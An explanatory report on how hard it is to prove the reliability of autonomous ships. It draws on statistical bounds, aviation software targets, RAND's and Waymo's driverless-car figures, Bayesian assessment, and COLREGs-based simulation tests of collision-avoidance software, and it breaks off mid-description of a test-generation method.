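# Why the reliability of autonomous systems is hard to demonstrate, and what this means for deployment: the evidence from ships

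## Being able to do a task and being shown to do it reliably

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its functions, such as steering, lookout or engine control, without human control, whether or not people are aboard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. Several companies and navies have built them. PortCalls reported in *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) that IMO noted the number of crewless or remotely operated ships is still small, although more and more of them are passing tests. The difference between capability and reliability is one of several possible reasons why passing tests has not put more of these ships into ordinary service.

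A system's capability is what it has done at least once, or under stated test conditions. Its reliability is the probability that it performs its task without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. One successful voyage in calm weather proves capability but is weak evidence of reliability, which concerns future voyages, including the one in fog with a broken radar and a fishing boat that ignores the rules. A navigation system that fails on one voyage in ten will still complete its first voyage nine times out of ten, so one success barely distinguishes it from a system that fails once in a hundred thousand voyages. Over a hundred voyages, the first system will almost certainly fail at least once, while the second will very probably complete them all.

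The argument that follows from this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A single example is enough to show a capability.
2. A claim of reliability covers all the conditions in which the system may work, so it needs evidence from across those conditions.
3. The more harm a failure can do, the more evidence it takes before anyone can responsibly leave the system alone.
4. Therefore a system can be technically ready before anyone can approve it to work alone.

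Designers can make reliability easier to demonstrate by limiting their claim to fixed operating conditions, the stated limits of route, weather, traffic and equipment within which the system may work. A ferry that crosses one sheltered fjord in daylight needs evidence only for those conditions. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes most trials so far as case-by-case exercises within limited conditions.

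Safety engineers in other industries already apply premise 3. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, grades those functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Each step up cuts the tolerated rate of dangerous failure by a factor of ten, and the evidence a developer must supply increases with the level, as Barker and colleagues explain. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code of May 2026, contains a similar rule that the detail in an application for approval should be in proportion to the ship's complexity, novelty and risk.

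Deck officers do not have to provide this much evidence of reliability. They take courses, serve time at sea and sit an examination, and can then stand a night watch alone after a finite set of demonstrations. But the examiner can also rely on the long record of officers with the same certificate, and a person who copes with one crossing situation will usually cope with a slightly different one. New navigation software has no such record. If it was trained on examples instead of written rule by rule, it may also fail on a scene that a person would find familiar. Barker and colleagues note that the output of such software can vary with training data, weather and unexpected objects, whereas the older assurance methods assume systems that behave the same way every time.

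This reply to the sceptic weakens as software builds up its own track record. But each change to the software puts part of that record in doubt, and how much is disputed. The Society of Maritime Industries, a UK trade association, complains in *Unlocking the UK's Maritime Autonomy Opportunity* that even minor updates can trigger a disproportionate round of re-approval.

The conclusion is only that a gap can exist between a system being ready and being approved. The size of the gap depends on how rare a failure the approver wants to exclude, since excluding rarer failures requires a longer record without failures. Whether this gap is what keeps crews on ships is an empirical question.

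### Reliability, availability, safety and assurance

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) entry, in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance run. A companion entry, on *reliability* as a measure, defines it as the probability, R(t₁, t₂), of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂ under given conditions. A figure such as "99.9% reliable" therefore has no meaning without a stated interval and conditions.

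Availability is the ability to be in a state to perform as required. According to Electropedia, it depends not only on reliability but also on how easily people can maintain the equipment and what support they have. Safety is a separate property, which Electropedia defines as freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside world.

Suppose a cargo ship's engine stops at random, on average once every thirty days of running, and its engineers restart it in two hours.

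- **Availability** is about 99.7%, since the engine runs 720 hours out of every 722.
- **Reliability** over a ten-day crossing is only about 72%. With a constant failure rate of one stop per thirty days, R = e^(−10/30) ≈ 0.72.
- **Safety** depends on where the engine stops. Two hours adrift in mid-ocean will usually harm nobody; two hours adrift in a narrow channel can put the ship on the rocks. The engine is equally reliable in both places.

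If a ship no longer carries engineers, its availability falls sharply even if the engine stops no more often than before, because the ship has to wait for a tug after each breakdown.

Assurance means gathering and judging evidence about properties like these. Assured reliability is the level of reliability that the available evidence justifies claiming, and it may be far below the true level. Suppose the owner's whole record is one ten-day crossing without a stop. The ship's true reliability is 72%, but a ship that completes only one crossing in twenty would have a 5% chance of producing the same record, so a statistician who wants 95% confidence can claim only that the reliability is at least 5%.

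Developers rarely rely on a service record alone. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *The transformation of maritime operations*, a post for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, Molloy (2025) recommends safety cases to shipping because aerospace and other safety-critical industries already use them to combine argument with results from testing and simulation. A good safety case can raise assured reliability well above what the voyages alone would support, if its readers accept the argument.

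### Autonomous and uncrewed

For a review of its existing rules, IMO sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with automated processes and decision support | Yes |
| 2 | People at another location | Yes, and able to take over |
| 3 | People at another location | No |
| 4 | The ship's own operating system, which decides and acts by itself | No condition either way |

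The scale mixes two properties, how a ship is controlled and whether it has a crew. Degrees 2 and 3 use the same method of control, but a degree 3 ship is uncrewed, meaning that nobody is aboard. None of its decisions need to be automated, because a person at a remote operations centre, a shore station from which people monitor or control ships, can do all of the steering. A ship that navigates itself may still carry a full crew to look after the engines and cargo and to take over if the navigation goes wrong. Specialists also confuse the two properties. Barker and colleagues describe degree 4 as a ship without crew, but IMO's definition does not include that condition.

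ABS, an American classification society (a body that sets technical rules for ships and certifies compliance), warns against equating autonomous functions with unmanned operations. It classifies individual functions instead of whole ships, and divides each function into monitoring, analysis, decision and action. A function is autonomous if systems perform all four stages, and semi-autonomous if the decision or the action depends on a human. The terms are looser when applied to a whole ship. A semi-autonomous ship is operated by the machine while a person aboard or ashore supervises and is ready to intervene. A fully autonomous ship needs no person as a fallback within its stated operating conditions.

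Before an officer can hand the controls to a machine, its developer has to show that it makes good decisions in traffic. If the crew is to leave the ship as well, someone also has to show what happens when a fuel filter clogs, a fire starts or a mooring line parts. Even a perfect record in collision avoidance is not evidence about any of these events.

IMO has since dropped the degrees of autonomy. Its new code deals instead with functions and modes of operation, as Shahbakhsh (2026) explains in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, an article for the trade body Shipping Australia. One function may be autonomous while another is under remote control and a third needs people aboard, and the arrangement can change during a voyage. Under the code, equipment is "autonomous" only if its makers have designed *and verified* it to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without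 human intervention. By that definition, a ship that steers itself well is not autonomous until that ability has been verified.

### Who must be convinced

Approval starts with the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies. Its maritime authority, called "the Administration" in IMO documents, issues the ship's safety certificates or authorises another organisation to do so, usually a classification society such as DNV, ClassNK or ABS. The society's engineers tend to be the ones who read the test reports.

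The coastal state, the country whose waters the ship enters, has its own shoreline and traffic to protect, so a certificate from the flag state does not decide whether it will accept the ship. The resolution by which IMO adopted its code asks governments to facilitate these ships provided they are satisfied that the ships comply, together with any additional measures they need within their own jurisdictions. On a purely domestic route, the same government is both flag state and coastal state, which makes such routes an easy place to begin.

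The insurer pays if the ship hits something, and the Society of Maritime Industries counts insurers' requirements as part of the evidence a developer must assemble. Insurers can charge more where they doubt the evidence, which a certifying authority mostly cannot do. Owners also have to want the ship, and they care about availability and cost as well as safety. A ship that is perfectly safe because it stops whenever it meets something unfamiliar is of little use to them.

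None of these parties works to an agreed figure for reliability. The Society observes that in debates about autonomy, "safe" normally means whatever satisfies the administration. The reliability clause in IMO's code contains no failure rate and calls for systems to perform their functions effectively over the period the manufacturer specifies. The same test results may therefore satisfy one authority but not another, and the Society reports that British certifying bodies already interpret software requirements inconsistently.

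### Three explanations for slow deployment

Molloy attributes the slow adoption of autonomy at sea to a lack of assurance frameworks, to regulatory uncertainty and to a lack of compelling business cases. He does not rank these explanations, but they compete with each other because they lead to different predictions.

Barker and colleagues ask why autonomous vessels have not replaced crewed ones at scale if their benefits are so large, and attribute this partly to problems with assurance. Existing assurance methods either assume repeatable behaviour or rely on human operators to reduce risk, so they are poorly suited to vessels without operators. If this is the main obstacle, approvals should come first where operating conditions are narrow or a failure would do little harm, and should widen as operating records grow. But from outside, a reliable system without evidence is hard to tell from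 an unreliable one, so missing evidence can also mean that the system is not good enough.

One view is that the technology is ready, or nearly so, but the law has no settled procedure for accepting it. The Society of Maritime Industries blames prescriptive British rules that suit neither adaptive software nor remote operation. In *Act now, not later*, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper says technology is also advancing faster than international law, with a patchwork of rules until a mandatory IMO code enters into force, which the firm expects on 1 January 2032. If the firm is right, we would expect countries that write rules or grant exemptions early to pull ahead in deployment, and crews to leave ships soon after the rules change.

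De Jong (2019), then a marketing and sales director at the classification society Bureau Veritas, argued in *Autonomous ships* that the investment needed for a bulk carrier or container ship to sail safely without a crew was far too high compared with the cost of a normal crew of 10 to 35 people. He gave no figures for the investment, the article is seven years old, and he thought a shortage of seafarers might make the investment worthwhile. His reasoning still suggests that owners who already have permission to sail without a crew will often keep one, and that uncrewed vessels will appear first where a crew is expensive relative to the job or where the job is dangerous.

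The safety engineers say the obstacle is assurance, the lawyers say it is the law, and the trade association, whose members would gain from lighter and clearer rules, says it is regulation. Any of them may be right, but a view that matches its holder's profession or interests is weak evidence of where the obstacle lies.

The three explanations (missing evidence, missing law and a poor business case) also affect one another. Testing costs money, so a poor business case means less evidence. Governments hesitate to write binding rules for machines without a service record, so missing evidence may explain some of the missing law. The success of a small vessel on a short domestic route is consistent with all three explanations, which limits what anyone can learn from it. Cases where one obstacle is absent are more informative. If the law already offers a route to approval and a willing owner still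 gets only a restricted permit, the obstacle is more likely to be evidence. If an owner has full permission and still keeps the crew aboard, the law cannot be the reason.

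## Driverless cars: how many miles a proof takes

If crews remain on ships because evidence of reliability is missing, that evidence must be hard to collect. Cars are the best case for measuring the difficulty, because driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary service, while autonomous ships are still few. The same calculation of how much evidence is needed applies to both.

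### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate λ, per hour or per mile. The probability that it runs for an exposure t (so many hours or miles) without failing is

P(no failure in t) = e^(−λt)

After a clean run of length t, a statistician who wants 95% confidence rules out every λ that had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean record. The borderline value satisfies e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. With 95% confidence, then, λ is below 3/t. Turned round, a developer who wants to show that the failure rate is below λ needs a clean run of about

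t ≈ 3/λ

To show that a machine fails less than once in a thousand hours on average, its developer has to run it for three thousand hours without a failure. By the same calculation, the ship's single ten-day crossing without a stop gives an upper bound of 0.3 stops a day.

The multiplier of 3 is for 95% confidence. It falls to 0.7 for 50% confidence and rises to 4.6 for 99%. At 95% confidence, it also rises if the system fails during the test, to 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. A demonstration at 95% confidence therefore takes at least 3/λ miles, and that distance is enough only if the system has no failures.

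"95% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the system was to be good enough before the test began.

### Aircraft software and the one-in-a-billion target

Aviation faced this problem decades before driverless cars did. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the most quoted safety requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). The figure excluded software faults. They point out that this rate still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That is not especially strict,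 because an aircraft has many critical systems and the 10% chance applies to each.

The zero-failure bound requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure to prove that rate. The 10% figure implies that the whole fleet would log about 10⁸ hours in those 30 years, a thirtieth of the hours required. Even if every aircraft of the type flew safely until it was scrapped, the record would not prove that the type had met the requirement.

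Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, reached the same conclusion about software that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or roughly one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. One such system would take 1.1 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A test that can distinguish the target system from one ten times worse has to run until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

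They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to find and fix bugs, watch the failure rate fall and project the curve forward. In one program from an earlier NASA experiment, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one bug had been removed to less than 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers first find the bugs that cause frequent failures and are left with those that almost never appear, so each fix takes longer and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

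The other way is redundancy. If separate teams write several versions of the program and the versions fail independently, a vote among them will fail far more rarely than any one version, and nobody has to test the combination for a million years. But that independence also needs evidence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. The same doubt would apply to a ship that relied on two collision-avoidance systems from different suppliers.

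In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and thought their main point still held, though they denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now about whether the simulator and the program that marks its results were correct, rather than about the length of the test.

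They were also unhappy with how the aviation industry handled the problem. As they paraphrase it, the industry's software standard, DO-178B, demanded a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove it, settled for another, insufficient method of certification. Authorities still approved aircraft software without statistical proof of its reliability. A lack of such proof therefore stops deployment, including that of autonomous ships, only when the approver also finds the substitutes unconvincing.

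### The calculation for cars in 2016

Driverless cars have an easier target than aircraft software because the standard is set by human drivers, who crash fairly often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Google's fleet had by then covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, nearly always with a trained operator ready to take over.

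Their benchmarks were the American rates for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They assumed that the cars' failure rate stayed constant and that the human rate was known exactly. To turn miles into years, they imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
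|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, from a record without failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million is the zero-failure bound, 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The requirement rises to billions of miles when the death rate must be measured precisely. Measuring it to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving. The last row also assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and a 5% reduction in the death rate would require 215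 billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release through test driving alone. They called for other methods, including simulation and tests of chosen scenarios, and for pilot schemes whose results regulators would use to revise the rules.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper for the engineering society SAE, objects that these calculations, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without that approximation. It hardly affects the 11 billion, because the cars would be expected to cause about 99 deaths over that distance. The objection matters more if the cars are much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the RAND formula gives about 177 million miles, which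 is too low, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, still far below 11 billion. The famous figure of billions of miles therefore applies to cars that are only slightly better than human drivers.

### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has since accumulated miles faster than the RAND report allowed for. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, they had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

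Waymo's later figures run to the end of June 2026, and its miles by city add up to 271 million: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo gives the reduction in crashes both as a percentage and as a number, which together imply roughly how many crashes its cars had and how many human drivers would have had.

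| Outcome | Reduction | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% (55 fewer) | about 58 | about 3 | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% (357 fewer) | about 435 | about 78 | 78% to 86% |

The last three columns are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not error in the human benchmark. But even at the upper end of the interval for serious crashes, about nine instead of three, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for human drivers to be as safe.

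At the national death rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have had about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. That mileage is just short of the 275 million miles needed, with no deaths, to show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the human rate. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) made the same point about an earlier dataset of 96 million miles. The reduction in serious injuries appeared real, but with about one death expected per 100 million miles, the dataset was too small to show much about deaths.

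Waymo may fairly soon have driven enough miles to show that its cars are also involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Its fleet added about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, more than twice what RAND's imaginary fleet would drive in a year. At that pace, it will reach 580 million miles in about another eighteen months, which will probably be enough if the cars are involved in 80% fewer deaths. If they are only 20% better, it will take more than fifty years.

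Inferring the death rate from the injury rate would avoid the wait, but it is unreliable because the reduction in crashes differs by severity. Waymo's cars have about 18% of the expected airbag crashes and 5% of the expected serious-injury crashes, so a forecast of serious injuries based on airbag crashes alone would have been more than three times the actual number. A forecast of deaths could instead be too low, especially if the cars have some rare kind of failure that people do not have.

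Another objection to the record is that it comes from the company that profits from it. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that Waymo reports its fleet's crashes to federal safety authorities. These checks make hidden crashes less likely, although Waymo still chooses the benchmark. According to Quartz, analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo partly answers this by comparing its cars with human drivers on surface streets rather than with drivers in general. This makes the comparison fair for those streets, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere, such as on a snowy mountain pass.

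Underreporting, by contrast, probably makes Waymo look worse than it should in comparison with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that human drivers fail to report about 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries. Unless the benchmark corrects for this, it understates how often human drivers crash and cause injuries.

So Waymo's record settles the question for serious injuries and airbag crashes in the cities where it drives, but not for deaths, and not for anywhere else. Kalra and Paddock asked how a developer could prove safety *before* release, and no developer did so for deaths or serious injuries. Waymo gathered its evidence while carrying passengers, so someone had to allow the first driverless miles on weaker evidence.

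### Why old miles lose their value

The bound assumes that neither the system nor its conditions change, which has never been true of Waymo's cars. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of Waymo's public tests, during which the company kept updating its software.

An update usually makes a system better, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it can also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad that fault may be. The only way they see to become confident that an update has not done this is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. On the strictest view, every update therefore resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. Waymo's fleet would need about sixteen months to drive the 275 million miles that the zero-failure test for deaths requires, so if Waymo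 updated its software more often than that, no single version would complete the test.

Zhao and colleagues note that a fatal crash would require a redesign that could make the earlier fatality data obsolete. On the strict view, a developer could then keep the car's earlier record only by leaving a known defect unfixed, which no sensible regulator would reward.

Miles driven by an old version still provide some evidence if there is reason to think the new version resembles it. Waymo's successive results offer such a reason. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported an 85% reduction in serious injuries in a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles. The reduction was then 92% in Waymo's analysis of about 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million. These totals are cumulative, so a recent deterioration might not show. But comparing the June figures with Waymo's March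 edition suggests that human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes in the latest quarter, and that Waymo's cars had none or almost none. A fleet of that size can replace its evidence on serious injuries in a few months, but not its evidence on deaths.

How much of the record should still count also depends on what changed. If a developer corrects the wording on a display, almost all of it should. If the developer retrains the software that recognises other vehicles, the software may behave differently in scenes that nobody thought to check. The British trade association's complaint about re-approval after minor updates is therefore fair for the display correction but weak for the retraining.

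Moving a system to new conditions has a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody has a dependable way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats a move to another country like a major software update. The system has one failure rate before the move and another after, and assessors have to state what they know about how the two are related. The same problem arises when a ship certified on one route is moved to another.

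Even with the same system in the same place, a long record may contain less evidence than it seems to. The bound assumes that each mile or voyage is a separate trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study what happens when failures cluster because the system meets a run of similar inputs that it cannot handle. If crossings are independent, a ship that fails on 1% of them has only a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without failure. If a failure on one crossing instead makes a failure on the next 90% likely, that chance rises to 73% in their model. The ship still fails on 1% of crossings in the long run, but the failures come together, perhaps in a week of fog, and 300 crossings in a fine summer may include no such week. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make reliability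 claims extremely optimistic.

### Counting what engineers knew before the test

The zero-failure bound depends only on the test results, so it is the same whether or not a car has a simple, separately checked emergency brake. Bayesian inference can take the brake into account. An assessor states how probable each failure rate was before the test (the prior), then uses the test results to update those probabilities.

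With few or no failures in the data, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Strigini and their colleagues therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which asks the assessor for much less:

- a goal, ε, the failure rate the engineers were aiming for;
- the confidence, θ, that they had met this goal before road testing began;
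- a floor below which the failure rate cannot be, because tyres and engines fail too.

Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. After a clean test, the least favourable case is that a car which met the goal only just met it, while a car which missed it is only just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. Such a car is the hardest kind to expose by driving. To reach 95% probability that the failure rate is below p, the number of clean miles is then

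n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, with a goal 100 times better. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car met the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, one who was 50% confident needs about 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure, and one who was 10% confident needs 476 million. The method therefore requires fewer miles than RAND's for assessors who start out confident and more for sceptics. Under it, a clean record never supports a claim stronger than the original goal.

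The result then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and formal checks of safety subsystems simple enough to verify, such as one that only stops the vehicle. The starting figure should be based on how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks in the past turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

That history is mostly missing. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the method needs eight successes and no failures. But success means a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers have, and proving that for just one earlier car would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. So the strong prior would depend on demonstrations harder than the one it was meant to shorten.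 In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry was still not collecting the basic data, such as how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false.

The method is more useful where the stakes are lower. Zhao and colleagues consider an inspection robot with a design goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, for which the developer needs to support a claim of no more than one in 1,000. With strong prior confidence that the robot meets the goal, this takes fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure bound. A developer can complete either distance in a few months.

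### The same sum for ships

Accident rates at sea are usually given per ship-year, which is one ship operating for one year. If conventional ships had an illustrative rate of one serious accident per 1,000 ship-years, operators of autonomous ships would need about 3,000 ship-years without a serious accident to show with 95% confidence that their ships are no worse. The table also gives the minimum number of accident-free ship-years that conservative Bayesian inference would require for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the ships meet a goal 100 times better than the assumed rate.

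| Fleet | Zero-failure bound (3,000 ship-years) | With 90% prior confidence (about 750 ship-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ships | 750 years | about 190 years |
| 100 ships | 30 years | about 7.5 years |

The time required depends on the assumed accident rate, but even if serious accidents were ten times as common, four ships would need 75 years to demonstrate their reliability.

Ten years without a serious accident on four such ships would prove very little about their safety. Those 40 ship-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one serious accident in 13 ship-years, which is 75 times the assumed rate. A fleet ten times as dangerous as conventional ships would have a 67% chance of the same record.

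Evidence is also harder to collect for ships than for taxis. Waymo runs its driving system in many cars at once and pools their miles. Four ships may differ in hull, engines, sensors and route, and the more they differ, the less can be learned about one from another's record. Operators can also count lesser events, such as false alarms, sensor faults and close passes, which is well worth doing because these happen often enough to measure within a season. But Waymo's figures suggest that the rate of serious accidents can't be inferred directly from the rate of minor ones.

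Authorities may still be able to approve an autonomous ship responsibly. No shipyard tests a new conventional design for 3,000 ship-years, and authorities accept such a design largely because it resembles ships that already have a record. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same practice in other branches of engineering, where each new design changes as little as possible from a trusted one. This is a good statistical reason to automate a ship one function at a time, because very little of the existing fleet's record would apply to a ship that lost its navigators and engineers at once. If a ship has automatic navigation but a conventional engine room, most of the fleet's engineering record still applies. Its developer then has to produce new evidence only about navigation, and less of it while an officer stands by to take over.

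## Collision avoidance: what tests in simulated traffic can show

Developers of automated navigation software have to show that it keeps clear of other ships. Because serious accidents are rare, sea trials with a few ships would take too long to show this. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulated traffic, where a computer can run thousands of encounters faster than real time. Someone must then decide whether the software handled each encounter correctly, which the rules of navigation leave partly to judgement.

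### What the rules require

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, or COLREGs, bind every ship, including one that a computer steers. When two power-driven ships in sight of each other risk colliding, their duties depend on how they approach:

| Encounter | Who must keep clear | What the other ship must do |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on (Rule 14) | Both ships, each by turning to starboard (right) | Not applicable |
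| Crossing (Rule 15) | The ship that has the other on its starboard side | Hold its course and speed |
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | The overtaking ship | Hold its course and speed |

When two ships risk colliding, the give-way ship must keep clear of the other, called the stand-on ship. Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to act early and substantially. Rule 17 requires the stand-on ship to hold its course at first. It may act once the give-way ship is clearly failing to act, and must do so when the give-way ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. Rule 8 covers how any ship should manoeuvre, and Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

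Some boundaries between these encounters are exact. A ship is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side. But Rule 14, which covers head-on encounters, gives no angle, only "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses". *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) uses a tolerance of 5°, which the user can change. Moving the other ship from 4° to 6° off the bow can therefore change which rule applies, and so whether the autonomous ship has to turn or hold its course. Under Rule 14, an officer who is in doubt must assume the encounter is head-on, but a programmer still has to decide how much doubt should trigger that assumption.

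Other terms are vaguer. Ships must keep to a "safe speed", act in "ample time", make manoeuvres that are "readily apparent" to others and show "good seamanship". Two miles may leave ample time for a harbour ferry but not for a loaded tanker. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drafters kept the rules flexible so that they would fit many situations.

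Researchers have tried to replace these terms with formulas, but anyone who sets a minimum angle for a "readily apparent" turn is deciding a question that the treaty left open. If a developer sets the minimum at 20° and a certifier sets it at 30°, a 25° turn will pass the developer's test and fail the certifier's. Running more tests would not resolve this disagreement, which comes more from a gap in the law than from a lack of evidence.

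Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which several human navigators manoeuvred by informal rules instead of the COLREGs, so software that follows the COLREGs exactly may still surprise the crews of nearby ships.

Autonomous ships are usually expected to be at least as safe as conventional ones, but this standard doesn't define what counts as a pass. Vasanthan and colleagues note that human behaviour is hard to measure, which leaves testers without a clear baseline. In *Charting the Course*, Oliver, who works for NavyX, the Royal Navy's unit for trying out autonomous vessels, thinks people will expect the software to be at least as good as a ship's master, and calls this almost impossible to measure. He adds that merchant masters are not checked again on how they apply the collision rules after they qualify.

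### Three ships with conflicting duties

The COLREGs describe encounters between two ships and give no explicit procedure for three. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at DNV, have published a set of 55 test situations, and one of them shows the difficulty. Suppose the autonomous ship is heading north:

- Ship A is 9.5 nautical miles away, 45° off the starboard bow. If nobody acts, it will collide with the autonomous ship in 19 minutes.
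- Ship B is 3.6 nautical miles away on the port (left) side, slightly behind the beam. If nobody acts, it will collide in 16 minutes.

A and B are both somewhat faster than the autonomous ship. Because A is to starboard, the autonomous ship must give way to it. But B has the autonomous ship on its starboard side, so B must give way and the autonomous ship must hold its course and speed. The autonomous ship cannot both alter course for A and hold its course for B.

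A turn to starboard would take the autonomous ship behind A and away from B's track. But B may already be turning to starboard to pass behind the autonomous ship, and the two would then be on similar courses, with the faster B closing from behind. Slowing down would let A pass ahead but could leave the autonomous ship in B's intended path. Waiting for B to move would use up time in which the autonomous ship should already be acting to avoid A.

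An experienced officer would probably make an early, large turn to starboard and then watch what B did. DNV lists Rule 2 among the rules that this case tests, but Rule 2 only permits a ship to depart from the other rules, without specifying what it should do instead. A scoring program that treats each pair of ships separately will deduct points whatever the ship does, either for holding its course towards A or for altering it in front of B. The test's designers therefore have to decide which duty counts for more.

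This kind of conflict is common in DNV's set. In six of the 15 situations with two other ships, the autonomous ship has to give way to one and stand on for the other.

### Running a simulated test

Testers first choose which encounters to simulate. They can take them from experienced navigators, accident reports or the positions that ships broadcast through the automatic identification system (AIS). But Porres, Azimi and colleagues (2021) reviewed ten years of research on navigation algorithms and found that most researchers tested theirs in simulation, often on just a few hand-designed scenarios.

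The Imazu problem, from 1987, is a well-known set of 22 situations for testing collision avoidance. Pedersen and colleagues object that it fixes every ship's position, course and speed, although a small change in any of these may completely alter how the software behaves. They also object that in situations with several ships, all are due to collide at the same point at the same moment, which is unlikely in real traffic.

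Their own program generates new encounters by working backwards. It calculates where the autonomous ship will be in 10 to 20 minutes and places the other ship somewhere in a circle around that point. It then picks a bearing and speed that suit the chosen type of encounter and works out where the other ship must start. If the result is the wrong type of encounter, or the other ship would have to cross land, the program tries again.

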